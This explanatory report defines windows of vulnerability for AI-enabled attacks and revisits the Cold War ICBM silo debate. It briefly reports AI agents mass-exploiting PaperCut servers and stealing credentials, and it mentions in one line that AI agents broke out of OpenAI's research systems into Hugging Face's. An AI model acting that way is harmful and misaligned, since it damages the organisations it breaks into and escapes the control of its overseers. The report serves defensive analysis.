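# Windows of vulnerability between dangerous AI capabilities and adequate defenses

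## What is a window of vulnerability, and how is its length defined?

A window of vulnerability is the period from when hostile actors can use a capability until defenses against it are adequate. One occurred in late August 2026 on servers running PaperCut, print-management software used by schools and offices. PaperCut's maker issued emergency fixes for flaws in the software on 27 and 28 August. *AI orchestrated campaign against PaperCut NG/MF* (2026), by GreyNoise, a security firm that monitors attack traffic across the internet, reports that an attacker began using AI agents to exploit the same flaws on 31 August. By the afternoon of 2 September, it reports, the agents had broken into at least 440 servers at 395 identified organizations in 48 countries.

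The phrase "window of vulnerability" became famous during the Cold War, in a dispute over whether Soviet missiles could destroy American ones in their silos. People now apply the idea to attacks that AI makes easier, above all in software and biology, and to the stability of nuclear deterrence. Defenders who miss a real window get hurt, while believing in an imaginary one wastes money and, between states, may frighten a rival into arming. Telling real windows from imaginary ones requires first defining exactly what to measure.

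In this report, a capability is a specific thing that somebody can do, such as writing a working exploit for a web browser. An exploit is code or input that uses a software flaw to gain unauthorized access or control. A countermeasure is anything that makes an attack fail or do less harm, such as a software patch, a vaccine, or a backup that keeps a hospital running while its network is down. New AI capabilities usually appear first in frontier models, the most capable models at a given time. Developers mostly run these models on their own machines, where they can monitor users and cut off their access. They can't do this with an open-weight model, because anyone can download its parameters, run it and modify it.

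A window of vulnerability differs from the offense-defense balance, which is how much an attacker must spend to succeed compared with what a defender must spend to prevent it. A window is a period of time, and it can be open even when the balance favors defenders. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, argues in *The Defender's Window* that AI may eventually favor defenders, since models that find flaws can also fix them and help prove software secure. He may well be right, but a hospital that has installed none of these defenses would still be open to attack tomorrow.

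### Three dates and a subtraction

Count time in months from the first demonstration of a capability, so that the demonstration falls at month 0. Let A be the month in which hostile actors gain the capability and s the month in which defensive work begins. D is the defense lead time: the time from the start of that work until the defense is in place where people need it. The defense is then ready at month s + D, and the window is whatever part of the wait falls after A:

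W = max(0, s + D − A)

The "max" makes the window's length zero, rather than negative, when a defense arrives early. The start date s can still be negative. For example, s is −12 if a good forecast persuades defenders to begin a year before anyone has demonstrated the capability.

In an invented example, attackers gain a new ability to exploit software at month 6. Browser makers need 4 months to defend against it, and the owners of hospital devices need 18. The table adds two variations on the start date.

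| Invented case | s | D | A | W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browsers, work starts at the demonstration | 0 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| Hospital devices, work starts at the demonstration | 0 | 18 | 6 | 12 |
| Browsers, work starts three months late | 3 | 4 | 6 | 1 |
| Hospital devices, work starts a year early | −12 | 18 | 6 | 0 |

One capability therefore opens many windows, so a claim about "the window" for AI hacking should specify which defenders it means. The browser makers have two months to spare, so a short delay would not leave them vulnerable. The hospitals have no slack, and every month of delay adds a month to their window. Starting a month sooner, finishing the work a month faster or delaying attackers by another month would each shorten the hospitals' window by the same amount.

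The 4- and 18-month figures are hypothetical, but the reason for the gap between them is real. In *Beyond Glasswing*, Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) describe hospitals, utilities and port authorities as organizations that lag in security, with old systems, little money for specialists, and operations that a hasty change could disrupt. OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, an open letter from August 2026, concedes that some systems cannot be patched without interrupting essential services, and asks their owners to protect them with other controls.

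Real cases complicate the formula in at least two ways. The "first demonstration" may be an attack, as it was with PaperCut. Criminals were already using the flaws before the company had any fix, as reported in Help Net Security's *PaperCut NG/MF vulnerabilities exploited in zero-day attacks* (2026). A is then zero, and the whole response time, s + D, is exposure. The end of D is also easy to misdate. PaperCut released one patch on 27 August and urged customers to install another the next day, and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *PaperCut security advisory (AV26-858)* (2026) listed every version before the second release as affected. Customers who had installed only the first patch were still vulnerable, as were those who had read the advisory but not yet installed the update, so D has to run until installation rather than publication.

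Starting early carries a risk that the table does not show. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may lock in measures that do not work, while governments that wait for conclusive data may leave people open to serious harm. A negative s depends on a forecast. If the forecast is wrong, the hospitals will have spent 18 months preparing for the wrong attack, or for one that never comes.

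### From length to harm

The formula treats a defense as absent until one day it is present. In practice protection spreads gradually, some owners patching in the first hour and some never, and attackers do not strike at a steady pace either. What matters in the end is the expected harm, which for each month is

number of systems × unprotected share × attack rate × harm per successful attack

added up over all the months from A onward. The attack rate here means the fraction of unprotected systems that attackers break into each month.

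Suppose there are 1,000 of the invented hospitals, and attackers break into 1% of the unprotected ones every month from month 6. If protection spreads evenly from month 0 to month 18, two-thirds of the hospitals are unprotected when the attacks begin, and that share falls steadily to zero. It averages one-third over those twelve months, so there are about 40 break-ins in total. If instead every hospital stays unprotected until month 18 and then all of them switch over together, there are about 120. W is 12 months in both cases, but the harm is three times as great in the second.

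A defense is adequate if it keeps expected harm below a level stated in advance, even if some attacks succeed. In the gradual case, there are nearly seven break-ins a month when the window opens. If three a month is tolerable, the window closes in month 12 or 13, less than seven months after it opens. If only one is tolerable, it closes in month 16. If none is tolerable, it stays open until the last hospital installs the patch, and in the real world it never closes, because some machines are never patched. Two analysts can therefore agree on every fact and still report windows of quite different lengths, which is a good reason to ask for the threshold first.

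In the PaperCut campaign, nearly all the harm fell within about 31 hours. According to GreyNoise's timeline, the agents started in earnest at 08:30 UTC on 1 September, got into 11 organizations in 26 seconds and 78 in the first hour, and had breached more than 223 servers by that night. At that rate, the harm depends little on the window's length in days and almost entirely on the share of servers that were unpatched that day. Harm per attack also varied greatly. The intruder breached 440 servers and took credentials from 280 of them, but won full administrative control of the network at only 12 organizations. In at least one case, a web firewall in front of the server defeated the attack. An estimate of harm therefore needs to include both the number of servers breached and the number of networks taken over.

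### When the harm starts before the capability exists

Cryptographers met a version of this problem earlier, and their solution has a term that the formula above lacks. A large enough quantum computer would break the public-key encryption now in use across the internet, and replacing that encryption everywhere takes years. Michele Mosca (2015), in *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers*, pointed out that systems meant to keep secrets for a long time have to switch even sooner than the rest. The rule known as Mosca's inequality puts this in three letters. Let x be the number of years for which a secret must stay secret, y the number of years the replacement will take, and z the number of years until a quantum computer can break the old encryption. There is reason to worry if

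x + y > z

An eavesdropper can record encrypted messages now and read them later. The last message under the old encryption goes out in year y and must stay secret for x years, until year y + x. If a machine that can break this encryption arrives before then, the eavesdropper can read that message too early.

In an invented example, secrets must last 10 years (x), replacing the encryption takes 5 (y), and a quantum computer arrives in 12 (z). The window formula gives W = 0, because the defense is ready (D = 5) seven years before the attacker (A = 12). Mosca's inequality still shows a problem, because x + y is 15, which is more than 12. Everything sent between year 2 and year 5 will become readable while it still matters, and this three-year stretch equals x + y − z.

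In the simple formula, D corresponds to y and A to z, but nothing corresponds to x, because the formula assumes that a defense protects from the day it is in place. That is nearly right for most software attacks, but a patch does not remove an intruder who is already inside or undo the theft of a password. GreyNoise saw the PaperCut attacker return to some victims days after first getting in.

The inputs to Mosca's inequality can be very uncertain. *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025* (Mosca and Piani, 2026) surveyed 26 experts, whose averaged estimates put the chance of a quantum computer able to break today's public-key encryption within ten years at 28% to 49%, according to quantum.security's summary. That range is wide, though it is the highest in the survey's seven editions. (Mosca also runs a company that specializes in quantum-safe security, which is a possible conflict of interest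 but not a reason to dismiss the survey.) Google plans to finish switching to post-quantum cryptography by 2029, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google sets 2029 timeline for post-quantum cryptography migration* (2026). The network company Cloudflare attributes the accelerated date to new results that cut the estimated size of the quantum computer required. Defenders can't choose z, the time until such a computer exists, but even if they can't predict it, they can work to shorten y, the time their own migration takes.

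### The adaptation buffer

The months before A matter as much as the months after. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, AI policy researcher Helen Toner calls the earlier period an "adaptation buffer", the limited time when defenders know what bad actors will soon be able to do with AI but the bad actors cannot do it yet. Toner measures this period from when a clear forecast of the capability exists, while Ee and Kraprayoon measure it from the first demonstration. A forecast may come a year or more before the demonstration, so the difference can be large.

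If B is the length of the buffer and defenders start work on its first day, the window formula shrinks to

W = max(0, D − B)

The window is the part of the lead time that the buffer does not cover. In the hypothetical hospital example, the buffer is 6 months and the lead time is 18 months, both counted from the demonstration, so the window is again 12 months. Forecasting the capability sooner or delaying its spread would lengthen the buffer, and Toner favors some of both.

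A buffer helps only if defenders use it. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Mythos model to a small group of organizations through Project Glasswing, and Ee and Kraprayoon treat this as a head start that defenders could easily waste. They compare it to China's "zero Covid" policy, which kept the virus out for about two years. During that time many elderly people remained unvaccinated, and the vaccines China used were weaker than the Western mRNA ones, so a wave of deaths followed when the policy ended. In the terms used here, B was long, but China did too little during it to prepare.

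Toner argues that the buffer ends because the cost of reaching any fixed level of capability, such as the ability to help a novice break into a power grid, falls quickly once one developer has reached it. She writes that a capability that first needs a world-class cluster can often run on a gaming chip only a couple of years later. The cost of training the best model in the world keeps rising, so anyone who wants to follow or limit the frontier can concentrate on a few enormous computing clusters, but terrorists and criminals need only the fixed level. Toner compares this to a world where, unlike in ours, the amount of uranium needed for a small bomb kept shrinking. Inspectors could begin by watching a few enrichment plants, but would end up suspicious of anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. How long the cost of an AI capability takes to fall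 is an empirical question; guesses from 2026 put open-weight models between "a few months" (Brockman) and about eight months (Ee and Kraprayoon) behind the frontier.

In a footnote, Toner considers the objection that the frontier may be what counts after all, because defenders with the newest model can beat attackers with last year's. She grants that this can work to some extent in some cases. It works best where D is already short, because a better model does not protect a hospital device until somebody has used it to build a fix, tested the fix and installed it, and those steps are what make D long.

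The distinction also helps identify which claims can be dated. "Attackers can write working browser exploits" becomes true in a particular month, and that month is A. "Attackers have dangerous AI" has no fixed date, because the standard for "dangerous AI" rises with each new model. A window defined that way cannot close, whatever defenders do, which is a reason for some suspicion of the claim.

### Two meanings of "window"

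Much of the writing from 2026 uses "window" to mean the buffer. Brockman published his essay that August, after AI agents had broken out of OpenAI's research systems and into Hugging Face's. He wrote, "The defender's window is open now," meaning that defenders still had time to prepare. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* defines the same phrase as a narrowing opportunity to use AI to close security gaps before attackers exploit them.

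Brockman's "defender's window" is nearly the reverse of a window of vulnerability. Defenders want the first to be long and the second to be short or absent, so "the window is closing" is bad news only in Brockman's sense. For a single capability and a single group of defenders, the time to prepare ends at A, when any exposure begins. From here on, "buffer" means the time to prepare and "window" means the time of exposure.

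A buffer and a window of vulnerability can exist in the same week, for different capabilities. In August, Brockman was telling companies that they had time to prepare for what attackers would do in the coming months. On August 31, the PaperCut attacker used OpenAI's Codex software to direct a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek and went from an empty workspace to control of a stranger's server in just under four hours, so the buffer for that skill had already ended.

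### Criminals, terrorists and states

This account best fits criminals and terrorists. There are many of them, they use whatever is cheap and available, and Toner thinks it is safe to assume that some will try. A is then roughly the date when a fixed capability becomes easy to get, and the attack rate rises soon after. Defenders can't count on attackers to hold back. The PaperCut attacker gave the agents a list of 28 countries to leave alone, but GreyNoise still counted 20 of the 440 servers in eight of those countries, including Brazil and South Africa.

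Nearly every term changes when the threat is a rival state. A rival government may build its own frontier models or steal someone else's, so A depends on that government's programs and spies, and hardly at all on what anyone can download. Limits on the frontier also make more sense between states. Toner considers chip export controls useless against somebody with eight processors in a basement, but much more realistic as a way to limit how many players can build the largest clusters. The countermeasure can also be of a different kind. A state that cannot block a nuclear attack may still deter one through second-strike capability, the ability to answer with a devastating nuclear attack of its own.

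Deterrence of that sort pushes the attack rate toward zero without changing the unprotected share. A country can therefore be vulnerable for years, in the sense that a rival could do it terrible damage, and suffer no harm because the rival never finds an attack worthwhile. Whether to call that period a window depends on what one believes about the rival's intentions, which are much harder to observe than its weapons.

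## Was there a window of vulnerability in American missile defenses in the 1970s and 1980s?

There probably wasn't a window of vulnerability, at least not in the years when people feared one. The dispute was about whether enough of America's nuclear missiles, which stood in hardened underground silos, would survive a Soviet first strike to deter the Soviet Union from trying one. "Missile defenses" is a slightly misleading name for this subject, because it suggests interceptors that shoot down incoming missiles.

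People who believed in the window expected that by the early 1980s (A in the window formula), the Soviet Union would be able to destroy most of these missiles in a single attack. They expected the remedy, a new generation of American missiles, in the mid to late 1980s, which left a window of perhaps five years.

### Silos, warheads and accuracy

An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) takes about half an hour to reach a target on another continent. The United States kept 1,000 Minuteman ICBMs in concrete silos designed to withstand a nearby nuclear explosion. Engineers express a silo's hardness as the blast pressure it can take, in pounds per square inch (psi). About 5 psi will flatten most houses. *The Uncertainties of a Preemptive Nuclear Attack* (Bunn and Tsipis, 1983) gives 2,000 psi as the usual estimate for a Minuteman silo.

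ICBMs made up only about a quarter of American strategic forces, with the rest on submarines and bombers. They were disproportionately important because they were both fast and accurate. Bombers take hours to arrive, and the submarine missiles of the time were too inaccurate to destroy an enemy silo, partly because a moving submarine's position and speed at launch are harder to determine than those of a fixed silo.

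For most of two decades, American silos were safe because Soviet warheads would have landed too far away to destroy them. Multiple warheads and better accuracy threatened to change that. When each missile carries one warhead, an attacker must use at least one missile for every missile it destroys. A missile with ten separately aimed warheads can attack five silos with two warheads each. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig, 2008) recounts that by the late 1970s, Americans often assumed the Soviet Union would soon be able to destroy about 90% of their ICBMs with as few as 210 of its own 1,400. With ten warheads each, 210 missiles would carry 2,100 warheads, about two for every American silo.

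The number of warheads a missile can carry depends on its throw weight, the weight of the payload it can deliver. Soviet missiles were bigger than American ones. American officials warned in a 1970s statement, reprinted in Air & Space Forces Magazine, that new Soviet missiles would raise the throw weight of the Soviet ICBM force from 6–7 million pounds to 10–12 million, enough for about 7,000 large warheads. According to the President's Commission on Strategic Forces (1983), the Soviet force had more than 5,000 warheads on nearly 1,400 missiles by 1983, and the American force had about 2,150 on 1,047. President Reagan had asked this panel, usually called the Scowcroft Commission, to decide the future of the American ICBM force.

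Accuracy is harder to measure from a satellite. The standard measure is the circular error probable (CEP), the radius of the circle within which half of a missile's warheads would land. The difference between a CEP of 250 meters and one of 400 meters hardly matters when the target is a city, but it matters a great deal when the target is a silo.

### Nitze's scenario

Paul Nitze made the best-known case for the window. He had been deputy secretary of defense under President Johnson, and helped to negotiate the first strategic arms agreements with Moscow before resigning in 1974. His article in *Foreign Affairs* of January 1976 is among the papers in the Joint Committee on Defense Production's *Civil Preparedness and Limited Nuclear War* (1976), the record of a congressional hearing at which he testified. *The Nitze Scenario*, a chapter of the biography *America's Cold Warrior*, follows the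 argument through his later speeches and letters. It runs roughly like this:

1. The Soviet Union deploys enough accurate warheads to aim two at every American silo while holding most of its missiles in reserve.
2. In a crisis it fires them, destroying about 90% of the American ICBMs but sparing American cities.
3. The president still has submarines and some bombers. Their weapons are too inaccurate or too slow to destroy the Soviet missiles still in their silos, but they can destroy cities.
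4. If the president attacks Soviet cities, whose people have already left or taken shelter, the Soviet reserve will destroy American cities. The president therefore does not retaliate.
5. Both governments can work this out in advance, so Moscow never has to attack. It can push harder in every dispute and expect Washington to back down, until the new American missiles arrive.

Nitze acknowledged to an audience at Yale in 1978 that a president with thousands of warheads left on submarines would hardly be helpless. But he argued that a threat to destroy Soviet cities works best against an attack on American cities, because after such an attack the president would have little left to lose. The threat is much less believable as an answer to an attack that spares the cities, since carrying it out would invite the Soviet Union to destroy them. In the 1976 article, Nitze therefore called for forces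 that could do more than punish an attack. He wanted them to be strong enough that, even if the Soviet Union struck first at American weapons and the United States struck back at Soviet ones, the result would be too even to tempt anyone.

In a September 1979 letter to Senator Frank Church, Nitze estimated that the United States would lose about 90% of its ICBMs, 35% of its submarine missiles and half of its bombers in a Soviet first strike. The Soviet Union would use about 35% of its ICBM warheads and less than 20% of its submarine missiles in the attack. It would then be well ahead in remaining forces, which Nitze considered the measure that mattered.

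The Soviet Union had backed down in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and Nitze credited American nuclear superiority. With the balance reversed, he expected the United States to back down in the next such crisis. He also had an argument for people who doubted that Soviet leaders wanted war. In 1914, once Austria began to mobilize, the other powers felt they had to mobilize too, because whoever was slower would be at a disadvantage. He thought governments would face the same pressure if one side could destroy the other's missiles by striking first, without using up its own force. According to the biography, this account of 1914 is too simple, but the worry about haste is sound whatever one thinks of Soviet intentions.

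The weakest part of the scenario is the assumption that evacuating cities would protect the Soviet population. Nitze cited a Soviet civil defense manual which estimated that evacuation and shelter would hold casualties to 3–4% of the population, even after a direct attack on cities. He admitted that the Soviets might be overestimating their program, but in July 1976 he told Jimmy Carter, then running for president, that by the mid-1980s an American retaliation would kill only 4.5% of the Soviet population. Other advisers present, including Carter's future secretary of defense, Harold Brown, objected that this was a worst case based on doubtful assumptions about civil defense and American targeting.

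Brown also had a deeper disagreement with Nitze. Nitze thought that a war with 100 million Soviet and 70 million American casualties was importantly different from one with the numbers reversed, and that American decisions would differ accordingly. Brown answered that nobody could tell one catastrophe of that size from another, and that the estimates were far too uncertain to support the distinction. I also doubt that a Soviet leader would have relied on that distinction in deciding to risk war.

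McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser during the Cuban missile crisis, took a position between the two. In 1978 he called Nitze's scenarios "highly implausible" but the growing exposure of the Minuteman silos "unpleasantly real." This leaves two separate questions: whether the Soviet Union could have destroyed the silos, and whether it would have gained anything from that ability.

### Two warheads per silo

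Let R be the lethal radius, the distance within which an explosion destroys the silo. It grows with the warhead's yield and shrinks as the silo gets harder. For a half-megaton warhead and a 2,000-psi silo, Bunn and Tsipis put it at roughly 300 meters. If misses scatter around the target in a bell curve, equally in all directions, then the chance that one warhead destroys one silo is

kill probability = 1 − 0.5^((R/CEP)^2)

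When R equals the CEP, the silo's chance of surviving is one half, by the definition of CEP. When R is twice the CEP, the chance drops to 0.5^4, or about 6%. Because the ratio of R to CEP is squared, modest changes in accuracy have large effects on survival.

Suppose R is 300 meters and the CEP is 250 meters, the American estimate for the best Soviet missiles of the early 1980s. R/CEP is then 1.2, and its square is 1.44. The silo survives one warhead with probability 0.5^1.44, or 0.37, so a single warhead has a 63% chance of destroying it. If a second warhead is independent of the first, the silo survives both with probability 0.37 × 0.37, or about 14%, so two warheads per silo destroy about 86% of silos. With a CEP of 400 meters, the chance of destroying a silo is 32% with one warhead and 54% with two.

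| CEP | One warhead | Two warheads | Silos left out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220 m | 72% | 92% | 76 |
| 250 m | 63% | 86% | 136 |
| 280 m | 55% | 80% | 204 |
| 350 m | 40% | 64% | 361 |
| 400 m | 32% | 54% | 458 |
| 430 m | 29% | 49% | 509 |

If the United States had declared 300 surviving silos an adequate defense, there would have been a window of vulnerability with a Soviet missile CEP of 280 meters or less, but not with a CEP of 350 meters or more. A 70-meter change in the estimated accuracy of Soviet missiles could therefore open or close the window, even if nobody built, moved or hardened a single missile.

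The Soviet Union could have tried to make up for poor accuracy by firing more warheads at each silo, but with an accuracy of 400 meters, it would have needed five per silo to destroy 86% of the silos. That is 5,000 warheads for the Minuteman force alone, or nearly all the ICBM warheads it had in 1983. It would have had almost no ICBMs left to threaten American cities, and the scenario depends on that reserve.

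These figures also assume that every missile works. Bunn and Tsipis thought 75% reliability was more plausible for Soviet ICBMs, which lowers the two-warhead result at 250 meters from 86% to 72%. That agrees with the 70–75% that the American Joint Chiefs of Staff cited at the time. With the same reliability, the result at 400 meters is only 43%.

### What the Soviet records show

After the Cold War, an archive at Stanford University received the papers of Vitalii Kataev, who had advised the Soviet Communist Party's Central Committee on the defense industry. The papers include test results and planning figures for the missiles in dispute. Podvig, a specialist in Russian nuclear forces, used them to check the American estimates.

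The argument had centered on improved versions of three missiles, known in the West as the SS-17, SS-18 and SS-19, which the Soviet Union began testing in October 1977. Under pressure from an outside panel, Team B, to take Soviet accuracy more seriously, American intelligence estimated the missiles' CEP at 220–280 meters. Flight tests of the SS-17 showed about 400 meters, and the other two performed similarly. The values in Kataev's papers run from 350 to 430 meters. The Soviet Union did not decide to develop ICBMs with a CEP of 220 meters until 1983, and it first deployed them in 1988.

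American intelligence analysts estimated in the early 1980s that the Soviet Union could already destroy 75–80% of the Minuteman force with two warheads per silo, and would be able to destroy about 90% by the middle of the decade. An earlier estimate was that by 1988 no more than about 17 of the 1,000 missiles would survive an attack. Podvig recalculated the Soviet capability year by year, using the accuracies and yields in the archive and the missiles actually in service. By his figures, the Soviet force in 1991 was barely as capable as American analysts had believed it to be a decade earlier.

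That moves A from about 1981 to about 1991. The new American missiles, the MX and the submarine-launched Trident II, entered service in 1986 and 1990 (von Hippel 2024, *The 1970s ICBM 'Window of Vulnerability' Still Lingers*). If these missiles were the remedy, as believers in the window held, they arrived before the threat did, and W is zero.

American analysts also overestimated the hardness of Soviet silos, which mattered for Nitze's comparison of what each side would have left. Their estimates were as high as 5,000 psi, and in some cases 15,000–25,000 psi. In the archive, the hardest silos are rated at 1,500 psi, and about 40% of Soviet silos in 1979 were rated at 150 psi or less. Podvig calculates that only about 300 Soviet ICBMs would have been available to retaliate after an American first strike that year.

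Podvig sets out most of the data's limits in his notes. The test flights covered about 6,300 kilometers, while a real attack would have covered 8,000 to 9,000. Errors usually grow with distance, so the missiles would probably have been less accurate in war. Soviet engineers recorded a "maximum error" rather than a CEP, so Podvig estimated the CEP by dividing that figure by 2.3 and rounding the result. The archive has no figure for the hardness of American silos. He assumed 1,500 psi, along with 85% reliability and no interference between warheads, and all three assumptions favor the attacker more than those of Bunn and Tsipis. But he also notes that simple models like his tend to understate an attacker's power. With American inputs, his model reproduces the American projections, which suggests that his results differ because of the accuracy and yield figures rather than the method.

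Most of this evidence comes from one man's papers, but a later American intelligence estimate supports it. In 1985, American intelligence raised its estimate of the SS-19's CEP from about 220 meters to about 390, according to a history by John Prados that Podvig cites.

Podvig overstates his case when he writes that the Soviet force "never had the capability to destroy most" of the Minuteman missiles. If Soviet missiles reached the accuracy of the earlier American estimate in 1991, they could have destroyed about three-quarters of the Minutemen, and even at an accuracy of 400 meters the simple formula gives about half. His evidence supports the narrower claim that the capability came about ten years later than the Americans thought.

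He also argues that the Soviet Union was not trying to build a first-strike force. It spent heavily on early warning, mobile launchers and missiles that could still launch after a nuclear attack. Senior Soviet officers said much the same in interviews after the Cold War. This evidence is weaker than the test data, because a country planning to strike first would also want its remaining missiles to survive retaliation, and retired officers have reason to describe their plans as defensive. The most telling evidence is that the Soviet Union never deployed a guided warhead that would have made its missiles much more accurate, which a government in a hurry to destroy silos is unlikely to have passed up. It tested the warhead from 1978, shelved it in 1980, and began a successor in 1984 that it also never deployed.

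### Would the capability have mattered?

Even if the American estimates had been right, the United States could still have retaliated on a large scale. In 1983 it had about 5,000 warheads on submarines, more than twice as many as on its ICBMs. Applying Nitze's figure of 35% losses to that force leaves more than 3,000. According to Podvig, American intelligence estimated in 1980 that the submarines, bombers and any surviving ICBMs could destroy more than 70% of the Soviet Union's economic value. Nitze had granted that the United States could still destroy cities, but these figures show how much a Soviet leader would have risked by betting that the president would choose not to.

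That belief depended on the first strike looking limited. In 1974 Secretary of Defense James Schlesinger testified that an attack with one warhead per silo might kill about 800,000 people. Later official studies of an attack large enough to be militarily effective estimated 3.5 to 22 million deaths, according to a paper by the physicist Richard Garwin in the record of the Joint Committee on Defense Production. After several million deaths, a president might not reason as calmly as the scenario requires.

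The Scowcroft Commission explained that bombers and silos also protected each other, because Soviet planners would struggle to catch both the bombers and the ICBMs on the ground. Missiles from Soviet submarines near the coast could reach American bomber bases much sooner than Soviet ICBMs could reach the silos. If the Soviet Union fired both at once, nuclear explosions at the bomber bases would give the president more than a quarter of an hour to launch the American ICBMs before their silos were hit. If it held back the submarine missiles so that everything arrived together, the American bombers would take off as soon as radar and satellites detected the Soviet ICBMs.

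The president could also have launched the ICBMs while the Soviet warheads were still in flight. Von Hippel writes that the Pentagon adopted this option as an "interim" measure and has kept it ever since. It costs little and removes the vulnerability of the silos, but a false alarm could start a nuclear war.

Nobody had ever rehearsed such an attack at anything like full scale. Bunn and Tsipis point out that the usual calculation treats each warhead's error as independent, so the errors average out over 2,000 warheads. But some errors are shared. A mistake in the model of the earth's gravity, or an unexpected wind over a missile field, would push many warheads off in the same direction, and those errors would not average out. They found that a shared error below about 100 meters makes almost no difference, but thought larger ones could not be ruled out. With a CEP of 250 meters, a shared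 error of 200 meters would cut the two-warhead result from 86% to about 74%.

The second warhead also has to survive the explosion of the first, which gives off radiation, winds and debris that can destroy or deflect a warhead arriving soon afterward. This effect is called fratricide. Taking these uncertainties together, Bunn and Tsipis concluded in 1983 that Soviet leaders could not reasonably have been confident of destroying much more than half of the American ICBMs. They concluded this even though they accepted the American estimate of Soviet accuracy, which later turned out to be too high. A defender may sensibly plan for the worst plausible attack, but American debates mostly overlooked that an attacker has to consider the worst plausible failure.

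Retaliation might also have failed. At the 1976 hearing of the Joint Committee on Defense Production, the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn said he was not at all sure either side had a reliable second strike, because those forces had never been through a war either. He claimed that researchers had since discovered weapons effects that could have stopped most of the retaliation by forces deployed at the time. This is a fair warning against complacency, but it would give an attacker little reassurance, because the attacker would need a complicated plan to work on the first attempt and the victim's forces to fail as well.

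Garwin doubted that the silos needed to stay so exposed. An incoming warhead had to explode within a few hundred meters of its target, and he argued that a fuse triggered by contact with the ground was the only dependable way to do that. He therefore proposed planting rows of thin steel rods around each silo, using about $60,000 worth of steel, so that a warhead would smash into a rod and be destroyed before it could explode. He admitted that an attacker could clear the rods with earlier explosions, and suggested guns and curtains of steel pellets as well, though a treaty limiting antimissile systems appeared to forbid those. The Pentagon showed little interest, so nobody knows how well his ideas would have worked. His reasoning about timing is still useful. He argued that if the United States could install such defenses faster than the Soviet Union could deploy accurate missiles, it could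 wait until the threat was clearly coming.

### The Scowcroft Commission and the argument from perceptions

The Scowcroft Commission, which is often remembered for closing the window, reported in April 1983 that the Soviet Union could probably destroy almost all of the 1,047 American silos with only part of its ICBM force. This was a more pessimistic estimate than the Joint Chiefs' 70–75%. But the commission also considered how the bombers and ICBMs protected each other, and concluded that the vulnerability of the silos "viewed in isolation" did not justify emergency measures such as building new clusters of silos or defending them with interceptors.

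The report made one exception, for a surprise attack with thousands of warheads on the missile fields and no early strike on the bomber bases. It cited the submarines, the bombers and the uncertainties any Soviet planner would face as the safeguards against such an attack. It also said the silos would probably become less safe as missiles became more accurate, and recommended developing a small single-warhead missile that would be a less rewarding target and could be made mobile. On April 19 Reagan endorsed the report, including its proposal to put 100 MX missiles in existing Minuteman silos, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*.

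The report also contains the best reply to those who thought the vulnerability did not matter. If the nuclear balance could be separated from the rest of world politics, the Commission wrote, an imbalance would matter little unless it were large enough to tempt someone into war. But the Commission thought that Soviet leaders' view of the balance affected how boldly they behaved, and that they could coerce the United States if Americans merely believed a successful attack was possible. On this view, a window of vulnerability can do harm even if no attack occurs, and even if the attacker lacks the capability.

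The argument still has defenders. The National Institute for Public Policy (2024) republished parts of the report as a guide to present policy. It also printed passages about Henry Kissinger, who suggested in 1974 that nuclear superiority was meaningless, but by 1979 thought American superiority had been valuable and a Soviet lead would be dangerous.

This argument has some merit, because governments do act on beliefs about power. Allies who doubted American protection might have made concessions to Moscow however accurate the Soviet SS-18 missile really was. The evidence that they did so, or that Soviet leaders grew bolder because they believed American missile silos were vulnerable, is much weaker. Nitze saw the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 as confirmation of this boldness, but the Soviet Union had also invaded Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968, when the United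 States was well ahead in nuclear weapons.

Soviet planners knew from their own tests that their missiles were less accurate than the Americans believed. So if the supposed vulnerability gave Moscow leverage, much of it must have come from fear in Washington and allied capitals. Public warnings that the United States would soon be unable to respond must have added to that fear. A more accurate estimate would have reduced the fear at very little cost.

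The Scowcroft Commission wanted the MX missile partly to correct the perceived imbalance and to show Moscow that the United States had the will to compete, but the plan would have made more American warheads vulnerable. Each MX carried ten warheads, while each Minuteman III it replaced carried three. Two hundred Soviet warheads aimed at the 100 MX silos would therefore have threatened 1,000 American warheads instead of 300.

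## Why did Cold War estimates of such gaps go wrong?

Cold War estimates went wrong mostly because American analysts could see very little of the Soviet Union and had to guess what its leaders wanted to build. They overestimated Soviet forces in the 1950s, when Americans feared first a "bomber gap" and then a "missile gap." They underestimated them in the 1960s, then overestimated them again in the late 1970s, when Americans feared that a Soviet strike could destroy their missile silos.

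Most of the forecasts come from National Intelligence Estimates, the agreed judgments of the American intelligence agencies. Any agency could add a dissenting footnote. Raymond Garthoff's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities* compares many of the forecasts with what the Soviet Union later deployed. Garthoff had worked on such estimates at the CIA, so he was judging former colleagues as well as their critics.

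| Forecast | Number expected | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy bombers (made 1955–57) | 700–800 | never more than 150, plus 50 tankers |
| Medium jet bombers by 1958 (made 1954–57) | about 700 | more than twice that by 1960 |
| ICBMs by mid-1961 (made December 1957) | up to 500 | 4 |
| Shorter-range missile launchers by mid-1961, then level (made 1960) | 250 | 709 by mid-1964 |
| ICBMs by mid-1970 (made October 1964) | 400–700 | 1,371 |
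| Backfire bombers by 1984 (made by Team B, 1976) | 500 | 235 |

### The bomber gap

In 1955 the Soviet air force flew its new long-range bomber, the Bison, past a reviewing stand at an air display in Moscow. It apparently had only 10 Bisons, but according to *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, a CIA history of the episode, the same 10 appear to have flown past more than once in different formations, so there seemed to be at least 20. Since some of any air force's planes are always under repair, 20 in the air suggested up to 40 in service.

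In 1954 analysts expected about 100 Soviet jet heavy bombers by mid-1959. After the display they concluded that Moscow had begun a crash program, and they raised their forecasts to 700 or 800. The March 1956 estimate, which the CIA history reprints, is surprisingly frank that the evidence was sometimes fragmentary and that the forecast relied partly on the analysts' own idea of what Soviet leaders would think they required. It describes a force that the Soviet Union "could acquire" and probably would, though it does not say so with confidence. It also notes that the Soviet Union might concentrate on missiles instead, which it did. There was a public outcry despite these caveats.

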